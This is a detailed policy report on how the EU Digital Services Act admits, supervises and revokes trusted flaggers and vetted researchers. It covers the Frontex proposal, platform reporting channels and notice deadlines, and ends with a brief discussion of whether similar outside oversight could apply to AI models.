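# Trusted flaggers and vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act, and whether similar schemes could oversee AI models

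## The Digital Services Act and the outside bodies it gives a role

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, formally Regulation 2022/2065, is the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, the companies that transmit, store or publish material that other people supply. It covers any intermediary that serves people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, includes social networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel sites among its examples on its overview page, *The Digital Services Act*.

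Most of the law concerns companies and the authorities that supervise them, but it also gives outside bodies a legal role in monitoring online platforms. Trusted flaggers are organisations that report illegal content, and platforms must give their reports priority. Vetted researchers can obtain unpublished data from the largest platforms for one stated project at a time. Auditors check every year whether the largest platforms comply with the law.

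### Duties that grow with size

The DSA leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal content, which ranges from images of child sexual abuse to counterfeit goods and unlawful holiday lets. A company that stores such material for a user is not liable for it if it doesn't know about it, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. Article 8 also rules out any general duty to search for illegal material. Its removal therefore depends a good deal on somebody telling the company about it.

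The Digital Services Act sets basic duties for all intermediaries and adds more for certain types of service. Every intermediary, including internet access providers, must name a contact point and explain its content rules. Companies that host content must also let anyone report illegal material and give reasons to users whose posts they restrict. Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread content to the public, must in addition run a complaints system and prioritise reports from trusted flaggers. Micro and small firms are exempt from these additional platform duties.

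The Act places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. This report calls both "very large platforms". They must assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, undergo audits, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission an annual fee.

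These largest services came under the DSA in August 2023 and the rest in February 2024, according to the *Annual Activity Report Pursuant to art. 55 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The list reached 28 services on 31 August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. These three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). *Digital Services Act* (2026), by the legal scholar Peers, reports that Zalando and Amazon both challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost and appealed. A very large platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

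### Who supervises, and why Ireland matters

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that must act independently of government and industry. Most companies answer only to the authorities of the country where they have their main EU establishment. Very large platforms also answer to the Commission, which alone enforces the heaviest duties, including those on risk, audits and researcher access. The Commission and the platform's home country share enforcement of all other duties, but the home country may act only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

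This home-country rule gives much of the responsibility to Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 very large platforms on the list before the latest additions, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, another law firm briefing. Coordinators elsewhere in the EU also send it complaints. Germany's coordinator received more than 2,000 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025. Most concerned very large platforms with legal representatives in Ireland, and it forwarded those, according to MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025* (2026). Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, handled 32 complaints in the same year. It judged 11 of them likely infringements and sent them to Ireland and the Netherlands, according to its *Letno poročilo o dejavnostih na podlagi Akta o digitalnih storitvah*.

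The concentration is even greater for research, because the coordinator in the platform's home country decides who becomes a vetted researcher. A researcher in Warsaw may apply through the Polish coordinator, but that office only makes an initial assessment, and the Irish coordinator makes the final decision if the platform is based in Dublin. When Coimisiún na Meán surveyed prospective applicants in September 2025, respondents expected to file 448 applications within six months. Mason Hayes & Curran noted that 317 of these concerned services in Ireland. Trusted flaggers, by contrast, apply to the coordinator of their own country, and every online platform within the scope of the rules must recognise the result.

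### Why a law would enlist outsiders

The Commission and the home coordinator have the legal power to demand data from the largest platforms and require explanations of how their algorithms work. But they have to know what to ask for, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The recitals in the law's explanatory preamble justify research access partly as a way of "bridging information asymmetries". They give the example of how many people saw a post before the platform removed it. Nobody outside the company can reliably reconstruct that number once the post is gone.

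Language and staffing are another reason to give outside bodies a role, although this reason is easier to infer from the law's structure than to find in its text. Whether a post is illegal can depend on national law and local slang, and the EU has 27 member states and 24 official languages. A regulator would need a very large staff to read even a small sample of posts. Some organisations already employ people to do this kind of work. The recitals mention hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, groups that report racist and xenophobic content, and police units that refer terrorist material to platforms.

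Very large platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. To make the reports usable, their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library that AI assistants can query. Somebody still has to compare a company's account with what happens on its service, which takes time and access to data.

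The law divides this work among its three outside roles:

| | Trusted flagger (Article 22) | Vetted researcher (Article 40) | Auditor (Article 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who admits them** | The coordinator in the organisation's own country | The coordinator in the platform's home country | The platform hires them, within legal rules on independence and expertise |
| **What they receive** | Priority for their notices of illegal content | Non-public data for one stated project | Access to relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
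| **What they owe** | Careful, accurate notices and a public report at least once a year | Data security, disclosure of funding and free publication of results | A written report with an opinion on compliance |
| **Who pays** | The organisation, from its own sources | The researcher's own funders | The platform |

One outside body can use another's work. Auditors, for instance, may use studies by vetted researchers as evidence. Very large platforms pay the Commission's supervisory costs through an annual fee, which cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, but the DSA contains no similar levy to support flaggers or researchers.

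### What came before

Platforms were already working with outside flaggers under rules they set themselves. A study that the Commission published in May 2026 counted 47 voluntary schemes. Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society organisations 12 and governmental organisations four (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). YouTube's Priority Flagger programme and Meta's Trusted Partner programme both accepted organisations with expertise in any policy area. Other schemes had a narrower theme, such as hate speech or intellectual property. The organisers often chose members by reputation.

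Such an arrangement can work well while both sides want it to, but the company under scrutiny picks the people who scrutinise it and can stop listening to them. Researchers' access to data also depended on the company's willingness. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its programming interface in early 2023, and projects that had relied on it had no legal right to continued access.

Under the DSA, a public authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, now decides who counts as a trusted flagger or a vetted researcher, instead of the company. If a platform finds a flagger careless, only the coordinator can suspend or revoke its status. According to the recitals, a platform's commercial interests should not justify refusing data that an approved project needs.

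The change is only partial. Platforms still choose their auditors. Researchers who want only publicly accessible data, meaning data that any user could see, apply directly to the platform without an authority vetting them first, so the platform is the first to judge whether they qualify. Platforms may also still run voluntary schemes. They may give organisations without official status the same fast treatment, and may use their own schemes for content that is legal but breaks their house rules.

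The Commission has begun to review how the DSA works and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. Its call for evidence opened on 4 December 2026 and runs until 22 January 2027. The announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, invites responses from trusted flaggers, academics, civil society organisations, companies and national authorities. It lists the channels for reporting illegal content and the systems for handling complaints among the provisions to be reviewed. The list is open-ended but does not mention researcher access or audits, so people with experience of either may have to raise the subject themselves.

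### Notices and orders, items and systemic risks

A *notice* is a report to a platform that a specific item seems to be illegal. Anyone can send one, giving reasons, the item's exact location and, in most cases, a name and email address. The platform decides for itself what to do and tells the sender. An *order* comes from a court or an administrative authority acting under EU or national law. It must state its legal basis and explain why the content is illegal, and the company must report back on what it did.

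Platforms give priority to notices from trusted flaggers but still decide for themselves whether to act on them, even when the flagger is a police unit. Whoever sends a notice, if a diligent platform could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that an item is illegal, the platform counts as knowing about the item and can lose its protection from liability by leaving it up. This gives platforms a reason to remove material when in doubt, which is why the quality of notices matters so much.

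The other distinction is whether the outsider is looking at a single item of illegal content, such as a counterfeit handbag on a marketplace, or at what the DSA calls *systemic risk*, a large-scale risk to society from the design, functioning or use of a service. A ranking system that keeps pushing counterfeits to the top of the page falls under systemic risk. Article 34 covers the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being.

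Much of the content behind those harms may be lawful. A feed can damage teenagers' sleep without containing any illegal posts, and removing posts one by one would not fix it. Flaggers deal with individual items of content, while researchers must tie their projects to systemic risks or to the measures platforms take against them. Auditors examine compliance with the law's duties more broadly, including how a platform assesses and reduces these risks.

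### The question for AI models

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot is an example.

The DSA already covers some AI services. When the Commission made its first designations in 2023, an official expected systems such as ChatGPT to fall mainly under future AI legislation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. Three years later the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). By then ChatGPT had reported 120 million monthly users in the EU. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to websites,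 and said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

That designation subjects ChatGPT to risk assessments, audits and researcher access. It does not obviously bring in trusted flaggers, because Article 22 binds online platforms and the DSA treats search engines as a separate category. The designation also applies to only one service, while a developer can supply the same model to hundreds of other companies whose products have far fewer users. The EU regulates the models themselves under a separate law, the AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks from the most capable models.

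It is unclear whether a public authority could give civil society organisations comparable roles in examining general-purpose AI models, with a priority channel for their reports and a right to see what developers keep private. The platform schemes depend on conditions that may not hold for AI models. A trusted flagger can point to an item at a fixed web address and name the law it breaks. But someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model may be unable to get the model to repeat it, and the advice may not break any law.

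## How an organisation becomes a trusted flagger and how it can lose the status

Any organisation based in the EU can apply for trusted flagger status under Article 22 of the DSA, but individuals cannot. The organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of its own member state, which decides alone.

The applicant must show that it has particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content, that it is independent of every provider of online platforms, and that it flags content diligently, accurately and objectively. The conditions do not require independence from governments, and much of the dispute over the scheme starts from this gap. A coordinator who worries about an applicant's ties to the state has to raise them under the objectivity condition.

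Each trusted flagger has a designated area of expertise, such as scams or intellectual property, and platforms must prioritise its notices only within that area. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that the status is valid across the EU, so an anti-piracy firm that applied in Lithuania can send priority notices to a social network in Dublin.

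The coordinator passes the flagger's name and contact details to the Commission, which publishes them in a public database. BVDW (2026), a German association of digital companies, points out that the Commission's draft guidance doesn't say whether a platform's duty to prioritise the flagger's notices begins on the day of the coordinator's decision or the day the name appears in the database. Nobody has to tell platforms when the database changes. BVDW wants the duty to start with the database entry. Platforms could then check every claim to priority, although a slow update would delay priority for a flagger the coordinator had already approved.

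The law's recitals advise limiting the number of flaggers so that priority remains valuable, and encourage industry associations to apply. Article 22 itself sets no limit on the number of flaggers and no expiry date for the status.

### What goes into an application

Belgium's coordinator, the telecoms regulator BIPT, has published an unofficial guide to the documents applicants need. *Trusted Flagger Application List of Supporting Documents* begins with a mission statement and proof that the applicant is a legal entity in Belgium, such as its articles of association and company number. The rest of the list is organised by the three conditions for trusted flagger status.

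To assess expertise, BIPT asks applicants to explain how they produce a notice, if possible with a flow chart, and which software they use to find and store illegal material. It also asks for training materials, a chart of the flagging team and the members' CVs. Applicants may add anonymised examples of past notices, or proof that they belong to a network such as INHOPE, which links hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material.

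To show its independence, an applicant submits at least two years of accounts, a description of every source of funding and any contracts with platforms. A new organisation can send a business plan instead of accounts. The applicant must also disclose any interests that its directors, members or shareholders hold in platform companies.

To assess diligence and objectivity, BIPT asks for the internal rules the applicant's staff use to decide whether something is illegal, and for a way of correcting mistakes, such as having a second person check each notice. It also asks the applicant to describe its relationships with the state, politicians and political parties.

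Most of these documents describe the organisation, and few show how often its notices are right. BIPT makes figures on correct and incorrect notices optional, which is understandable because a body that has never flagged anything has none to give. But a coordinator can therefore approve an applicant on the quality of its procedures, and the platforms that receive its notices only find out later how accurate they are.

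Preparing an application takes time. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed eight people from seven trusted flaggers in late 2025. One of them, who led a team working on consumer issues, said the process had lasted six to seven months and taken several colleagues more than 200 hours in total, which is over five weeks of full-time work for one person. The status brings no funding. This is a single organisation's account, and the wait seems to depend heavily on the country. Some coordinators have approved several applicants within months while others have long backlogs and no public timetable, according to the *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) by eco, a German internet industry association that also runs a hotline for illegal content.

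The Commission wants to make the process less burdensome. Its draft guidelines include a common application form, and coordinators should not request evidence "beyond what is necessary", according to a passage quoted by Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations. Coordinators could also take applications out of order to fill areas with few flaggers. eco accepts this but wants coordinators to give each applicant an estimated date.

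### Who holds the status

There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026, according to Commission figures reported in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). Sekwenz and colleagues counted 46 in October 2025, so the number almost doubled in about a year. The earliest on the Commission's list is a Finnish copyright centre, which gained the status in March 2024.

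The Commission's list also gives each flagger's area of expertise. In April 2026 it contained 71 bodies in 21 member states. The totals below show how many bodies cover each area, and they add up to far more than 71 because many cover several.

| Area of expertise | Bodies | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 25 | Central Bank of Ireland |
| Illegal speech | 25 | LICRA, a French anti-racism league |
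| Cyber violence | 25 | HateAid, Germany |
| Intellectual property | 23 | Stichting BREIN, Netherlands |
| Protection of minors | 23 | ECPAT Sweden |
| Data protection and privacy | 14 | Vienna's Chamber of Labour |
| Violence | 13 | eLiberare, Romania |
| Public security | 11 | ANPAA, a French addiction charity |
| Illegal products | 9 | CropLife Lietuva, Lithuania |
| Cyber violence against women | 8 | Permesso Negato, Italy |
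| Civic discourse and elections | 5 | Debunk EU, Lithuania |
| Consumer information | 4 | vzbv, a German consumer federation |
| Incitement to self-harm | 4 | Telefono Azzurro, Italy |
| Animal welfare | 1 | IFAW France |

Intellectual property, cyber violence and the protection of minors were also among the most common subjects of the older voluntary schemes, according to Radel-Cormann. On the official list, 27 bodies cover a single area of expertise, which for 11 of them is intellectual property. At the other extreme, the French child-protection association e-Enfance covers eight areas. Euroconsumers complains that consumer organisations are barely represented, although their expertise would also fit scams, a category many flaggers already cover.

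A flagger's area is supposed to limit its privilege, but some of the labels are very broad. ANPAA's contact address refers to the Loi Évin, the French law that restricts alcohol advertising, yet its area is "risk for public security". This makes sense in light of BIPT's annex of illegal content, which places risks to public health under that heading, but a platform employee who saw only the label would be unlikely to guess that it covered a beer advert. One Hungarian hotline had no area on the list, leaving platforms unsure which of its notices have priority.

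Flaggers are also spread unevenly across countries. Italy had 10 in April, Austria and France had eight each, and Germany had four. Ireland, where many of the largest platforms are based, had one. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland and Spain had none, though at least one of them must have gained a flagger by November. Foreign flaggers can report content that reaches users in those countries, but they are less likely to know the language and the national law.

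Several trusted flaggers are companies, including the Italian firm Kopjra and Lithuania's Piracymeter, which both work on intellectual property. Jahangir describes a handful as public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that report scams. Belgium's equality body, Unia, and Romania's national institute for the study of the Holocaust, both public institutions, hold the status for illegal speech. None of the 90 trusted flaggers is a law enforcement body or an EU agency.

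### How a flagger can lose the status

A platform cannot revoke a trusted flagger's status, but it can start the process that may lead to revocation. If it has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, Article 22(6) requires it to send that information, with explanations and supporting documents, to the coordinator that granted the status. Some of the evidence may come from users' successful complaints about removals. One bad notice is not enough, but the law sets no specific number or percentage.

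The coordinator then considers whether there are legitimate reasons to investigate. If it opens an investigation based on a platform's report, it must suspend the flagger until the investigation ends, so the flagger loses its priority before anyone has found that it did something wrong.

Coordinators can also investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from a third party, such as a user whose post a platform took down. To revoke the status, the coordinator must find that the flagger no longer meets the three conditions. Before doing so, it must show the flagger its findings and let the flagger respond. Euroconsumers wants the final guidelines to add a reasonable deadline for that response and to distinguish a first problem from repeated failures.

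Paragraph 100 of the Commission's draft guidelines expects platforms to assess a flagger's bad notices in detail before reporting the flagger. eco objects that platforms should only have to hand over substantial evidence, and that the coordinator should do the assessing. A lighter burden would probably bring more careless flaggers to the coordinator's attention. But it would also make it easier for a platform to sideline a flagger it found inconvenient, because flaggers are suspended as soon as an investigation opens. For that reason, the Commission's more demanding version seems safer.

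No suspension or revocation appears to have become public by early December 2026. That could mean flaggers work carefully, or that few people are checking. BVDW says many platforms, particularly smaller ones, receive very few notices from trusted flaggers and some have received none, so they would have little to report even if a flagger were careless.

A trusted flagger can keep its status indefinitely if nobody reports it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* warns that an organisation that has become dormant or changed its purpose could keep its privileged access long after the reasons for granting it have gone. The initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, would make flaggers with government ties reapply every two years and meet minimum standards, such as a set share of precise and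 well-substantiated notices. Requiring every flagger to reapply in full would repeatedly impose the 200-hour burden on small charities. A short renewal based on the annual reports that flaggers already have to publish would catch many of the same cases with less work.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 22(8) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on granting, suspending and revoking the status. The Commission published a draft on 29 May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers*, 2026), took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt the final text in the second half of the year. The text was still a draft when Jahangir wrote about it on 18 November. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national coordinators together, met the next day, and its published summary does not mention the guidelines. No final version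 appears to have been published since then.

Even a final version of the guidelines would not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 22 means. But BVDW expects regulators and auditors to use the guidelines as a benchmark, which is why industry groups have argued over individual paragraphs.

On independence, the Commission considers that money from a platform is "not, in itself, incompatible" with the status. eco strongly supports this view, though it has an interest in the matter as an association of about 1,000 internet companies with its own hotline. It points out that hotlines for child abuse material have worked with platforms for up to 30 years, some with their financial support, and that a strict ban would exclude some of the most experienced applicants. Euroconsumers would go further and let coordinators ask about particular funding arrangements only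 if there were concrete signs of a problem. That seems the wrong way round, since a coordinator would often need the funding details to notice the problem.

The draft also confirms that private companies and owners of intellectual property can qualify, but it recommends closer scrutiny of them (Brandstätter, 2026, *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says*). Coordinators could, for instance, compare a commercial applicant's accuracy with that of other flaggers in the same area. BVDW objects that Article 22 does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants. eco adds that a security firm reporting phishing sites for its clients has a strong incentive to be accurate, because false alarms would damage its reputation with clients and platforms.

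This may be true of phishing, where the client gains nothing from the removal of an innocent site. But when rights holders pay a firm to get material taken down, they may not mind if it also removes some lawful material. Every applicant must be objective, so asking for more evidence of objectivity from those with a financial motive does not create a new condition. eco itself suggests that coordinators should make clear whose interests a flagger represents and check that its notices do not affect too much lawful content.

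In paragraph 31, the Commission recommends that national authorities with the power to order the removal of illegal content "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". An authority without such powers may qualify. A department within an authority that has them may also qualify if the department cannot issue orders itself and has "sufficient management and operational autonomy".

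In one of the draft's two examples, a coordinator rightly refuses trusted flagger status to a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms could not tell whether it was writing as a flagger or as an authority. In the other, a platform wrongly treats notices from an autonomous department as orders.

The second example shows how weak the exception for departments is. A letter from a ministry looks official whichever office sent it, and eco doubts that the distinction would work in practice. The Global Network Initiative wants the exception removed and notes that the draft does not define what counts as sufficient autonomy. The draft is already more cautious than the law's recitals, which name police units that refer terrorist content, including Europol's, as possible trusted flaggers.

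### Censorship by proxy

Critics mainly object that the scheme lets governments get lawful speech removed without going to court. Sekwenz and colleagues summarise two legal analyses. Appelman and Leerssen found three competing accounts of trusted flagging: it brings expertise and outside voices into content moderation, it lets public or private bodies exercise power without accountability, or it appears to include outsiders but does not change who has control. Van de Kerkhof warned of "censorship-by-proxy", particularly when public authorities act as flaggers, and called for tighter legal limits on flagging by the state.

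A government authority's order to remove a post comes with legal safeguards that a notice from the same authority lacks. If the platform removes the post because of a notice, whether out of caution or to save effort, the government gets the result it wanted without a court considering whether the post was illegal.

The digital rights group EFF and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 told the Commission in July that coordinators should generally refuse trusted flagger status to police, because police can already issue orders under the DSA. Their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) warns that platforms may check content less thoroughly when a trusted flagger has reported it, and may treat notices from law enforcement as if they were removal orders. The two organisations do not oppose the scheme as a whole. They value reporting by non-governmental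 groups and ask for those groups to be protected from abusive campaigns.

EFF and ARTICLE 19 also see a problem in the EU-wide reach of the status. A notice may clearly show that a post is illegal in Austria, but the same post may be legal in Denmark. The two groups object to a passage in the draft suggesting that a platform could also use a flagger's notice to identify illegality in other member states. Their caution seems justified, because a coordinator assesses an applicant's expertise, but Article 22 doesn't require that expertise to cover the laws of all 27 countries.

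The Global Network Initiative extends the objection to bodies that paragraph 31 would accept. A police unit that has no power to order removals meets the Commission's test, but it has an interest in the outcome if it is investigating the person whose post it flags. The initiative also points out that flaggers report only once a year, after the event. It wants platforms to tell users when a government body was behind a notice, and to publish separate rejection rates for governmental and other flaggers.

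Critics in the United States and some right-wing populists in Europe make the much broader accusation that the whole DSA is a censorship law that suppresses legal opinions. Some critics add that it shields European companies from American competitors. *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*, published in July 2026 by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, responds that many of these claims misrepresent the law or generalise from individual enforcement problems, and that the DSA protects free expression against the unchecked power of private platforms.

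The broad accusation does not fit the law on trusted flaggers, because other legislation defines what is illegal and the platform still decides on every notice. The Commission repeats in its draft guidelines that priority affects how soon a platform looks at a notice, and that the platform must still assess the content carefully. Trusted flaggers also send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the Commission figure that Euroconsumers cites.

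This reply is weaker against EFF, ARTICLE 19 and the Global Network Initiative, because they accept that the platform makes the decision but question how freely it will do so. The liability rules already give platforms a reason to remove posts when in doubt, and the pressure is greater when the notice comes from part of the state. The rejection rates that the Global Network Initiative wants would be good evidence of whether platforms give in to this pressure. The current list of flaggers is somewhat reassuring because it contains no police force and only a few public bodies, but the Commission has proposed adding a much more powerful public body.

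### The Frontex proposal

Jahangir reports that on 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, that would include a new Online Monitoring and Response Centre. The centre would search public social media posts for content connected with the EU's borders, notify platforms of illegal material and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission says smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised crossings and quickly adopt new technology.

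Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue formal orders requiring a platform to remove a post or hand over information about the user behind it. In November, EFF and 27 other organisations called for the withdrawal of these powers (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). In their letter, they predict that platforms will treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders".

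The Commission maintains that the proposal respects the difference between notices and orders. The proposal may even be compatible with a literal reading of paragraph 31, which concerns national authorities that can issue orders themselves, because Frontex is not a national authority and could only ask for an order. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, one of the groups opposing the proposal, told Jahangir that it goes against the Commission's own draft.

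Allen has the stronger argument, given the purpose of paragraph 31. The Commission wanted to spare platforms from guessing whether an authority was suggesting something or ordering it. A platform that rejected a notice from Frontex would know that the agency could go to a national authority about the same post, and perhaps about the user's identity too. A request from an EU agency with a formal right to make it carries more weight than a charity's report to the police, which any organisation can make. The letter's signatories doubt that national authorities would examine the agency's request independently.

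The three conditions in Article 22 would not necessarily prevent Frontex from becoming a trusted flagger. It is independent of platforms and could probably show expertise in smuggling. Showing objectivity would be harder, because the agency works to prevent the crossings that the posts advertise. The centre would also monitor disinformation, much of which is legal, and what the proposal calls hybrid threats. Frontex could send priority notices only about illegal content within its designated area, so defining that area narrowly would be very important.

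Under the ordinary rule, Poland's coordinator would decide, since Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw. That office, which had no trusted flagger on the April list, would then have to judge an EU agency whose application the Commission had written into a draft law. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on that law, and they could drop the trusted flagger status and keep much of the rest. Frontex can already send platforms ordinary notices, as anyone can, and platforms are free to treat them as urgent.

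## What platforms do with trusted flaggers' notices

A trusted flagger's notice goes through the same legal process as anyone else's, except that the platform must give it priority. The flagger finds an item, saves evidence, explains why the item is illegal and sends the notice through whatever channel the platform offers. The platform decides what to do and tells the flagger. If it restricts the item, it also gives its reasons to the user affected. The flagger publishes figures on its notices once a year.

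The process can fail even in a simple case. In 2025 the German consumer federation vzbv reported a marble run for small children on the marketplace AliExpress. An official EU safety warning already covered the toy because children could swallow parts of it, according to vzbv's *Trusted flagger* (2026). The federation sent AliExpress three notices that year and none led to a deletion, according to *The Trusted Flagger system still has issues* (2026) from the German news site heise online.

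### Finding an item and saving the evidence

Some flaggers start from reports by the public. The French association e-Enfance runs a helpline, 3018, which young people contact by phone, email or chat, according to its *Transparency Report 2025*. Point de Contact, a French hotline, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Much of a hotline's work is therefore sorting reports before it notifies any platform.

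Other flaggers do their own searches, including Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that investigates disinformation and scams. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, Debunk.org searches Meta's public advert library for pages that promote the same fraudulent web addresses and reports them as a network.

The flagger then has to prove what was online and when. A user may delete a post, and some formats disappear by design. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that vanishing Instagram videos were hard to report or document. HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, writes in *Rights without reach* that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram often show only a comment's approximate age, such as "two weeks old", so a screenshot does not establish when somebody posted it. X and the desktop version of Facebook show the exact date and time.

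Platforms also differ in the proof they ask for. One may want the account's name or ID number, while another may want a screenshot or a link. e-Enfance found that the requirements could vary within a single platform. e-Enfance's staff spend 60 to 75 minutes on an average report.

### Explaining which law the item breaks

A notice under Article 16 of the DSA, which applies to all senders, should explain why the item is illegal and state that the notice is accurate and made in good faith. The explanation matters because a notice puts the platform's protection from liability at risk only if it makes the illegality clear.

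Trusted flaggers can show fairly easily that a banned toy is illegal. An interviewee who works on consumer and product cases told Sekwenz and colleagues that their organisation had "a very high success rate", and that intellectual property infringements are more clear-cut than political content. For an insult or a threat, the flagger may have to explain the context and a national criminal provision to a moderator in another country. HateAid had 400 characters for this explanation on TikTok's ordinary reporting form.

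According to HateAid, Germany's coordinator requires someone who has passed at least the first state law examination to write or approve every notice. HateAid objects that this excludes specialised groups, such as counselling centres for stalking victims, and that platforms let moderators without legal training decide on the notices. The objection has some merit, although a platform's priority queue is only useful if the notices in it are well founded. A cheaper rule would let specialists write the notices and have a lawyer check only the unfamiliar or doubtful ones.

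### Six kinds of reporting channel

The law requires platforms to take "technical and organisational measures" to give trusted flaggers' notices priority, but it does not describe the channel for submitting them. e-Enfance sorted the channels it used in 2025 into six levels, from best to worst.

| Level | Channel | Examples | What the flagger can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dedicated portal | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay | Recognised status, tracking and a way to follow up or appeal |
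| 2 | Dedicated email address or form | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp | Priority in principle, no view of progress |
| 3 | The platform's general legal contact point | Shein | No guarantee of priority, no tracking |
| 4 | General form or email that mentions trusted flaggers | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit | Priority in principle, no tracking |
| 5 | General form or email that does not mention them | Temu, Twitch, Yubo, CapCut | The notice may end up among ordinary reports |
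| 6 | Missing or broken channel | Doxbin, Leakimedia | No way to report |

Platforms with better portals do not always remove a larger share of the content that trusted flaggers report. Telegram, at level 2, removed 29 of the 36 items that e-Enfance reported, while Discord, at level 1, removed 20 of 44. But a platform at level 5 may be unable to tell that a notice came from a trusted flagger, in which case it cannot give the notice priority.

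Sekwenz and colleagues give the most detailed account of using these channels. At the end of October 2025 they emailed every trusted flagger then on the Commission's list. Seven organisations agreed to interviews of about an hour each, and five of them also sent people to a 90-minute online workshop, where the researchers checked their conclusions with them. The group was small and self-selected, and the researchers did not interview platforms or regulators. The findings are good evidence that certain problems exist but cannot show how common they are.

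The most obvious problem was a cap on the number of web addresses per submission. Meta's portal accepted 20. Another platform accepted 10, through a link that expired after an hour, so slow flaggers had to request a new one. heise online found that the form vzbv used to report fake adverts also had space for only ten entries. One interviewee, whose organisation had sent reports by email before the DSA, described splitting a single report into 20, 30 or even 60 parts, each of which needed its own confirmation and its own line in a spreadsheet.

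Flaggers at the workshop worked around this by pasting extra addresses into the form's free-text field, but they worried that the platform's confirmations and public records would omit those addresses. Another platform required a personal phone number to open a flagger's account. One interviewee suspected that platforms made reporting hard on purpose because removals cost them revenue. The study cannot show whether this was deliberate, since badly coordinated software would have much the same effect.

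The Commission's draft guidelines would address several of these complaints. According to BVDW, they recommend that platforms provide dedicated and adequately staffed channels, secure ways to verify the sender, and a programming interface that would let a flagger's software submit notices in bulk. Platforms would also let flaggers retrieve information on past notices, preferably in a machine-readable format. BVDW objects that Article 22 refers to the ordinary Article 16 mechanism and does not prescribe a particular technology.

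That seems right as a reading of the law. Many smaller platforms receive so few notices from trusted flaggers that a programming interface would waste money, and a monitored email address could be enough. For a company like Meta, which receives thousands of links from a single flagger, a form with space for only 20 links is harder to defend as an organisational measure that ensures priority.

### What "priority" and "without undue delay" leave open

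Article 22(1), as quoted by Radel-Cormann, requires platforms to give trusted flaggers' notices priority and to process and decide on them "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in hours or days. Priority is relative to other notices, so a platform that took five weeks over trusted flaggers' notices and six weeks over everyone else's would meet that requirement but could still be breaking the law by taking too long.

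Under Recital 62, notices from trusted flaggers are expected to be quicker to process because the senders are competent. Processing times may still vary with the type of content, the quality of the notice and "the actual technical procedures put in place" for submitting it, according to the text reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter. Platforms design these procedures, so a generous reading of the recital would excuse delays caused by a platform's own clumsy submission form.

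Under the test in the Commission's draft, platforms should, on average, process trusted flaggers' notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW would instead use the median, the time within which half the notices are finished, because a few complex cases can distort an average. If a platform takes one day to decide each of nine notices and 91 days to decide a tenth, the average is ten days and the median is one. The DSA's transparency rules already require platforms to report medians.

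But a median can hide long delays. In the same example, the median would still be one day if four of the ten notices had waited three months. To show such delays, a platform could publish the median together with the share of notices still undecided after, say, a week.

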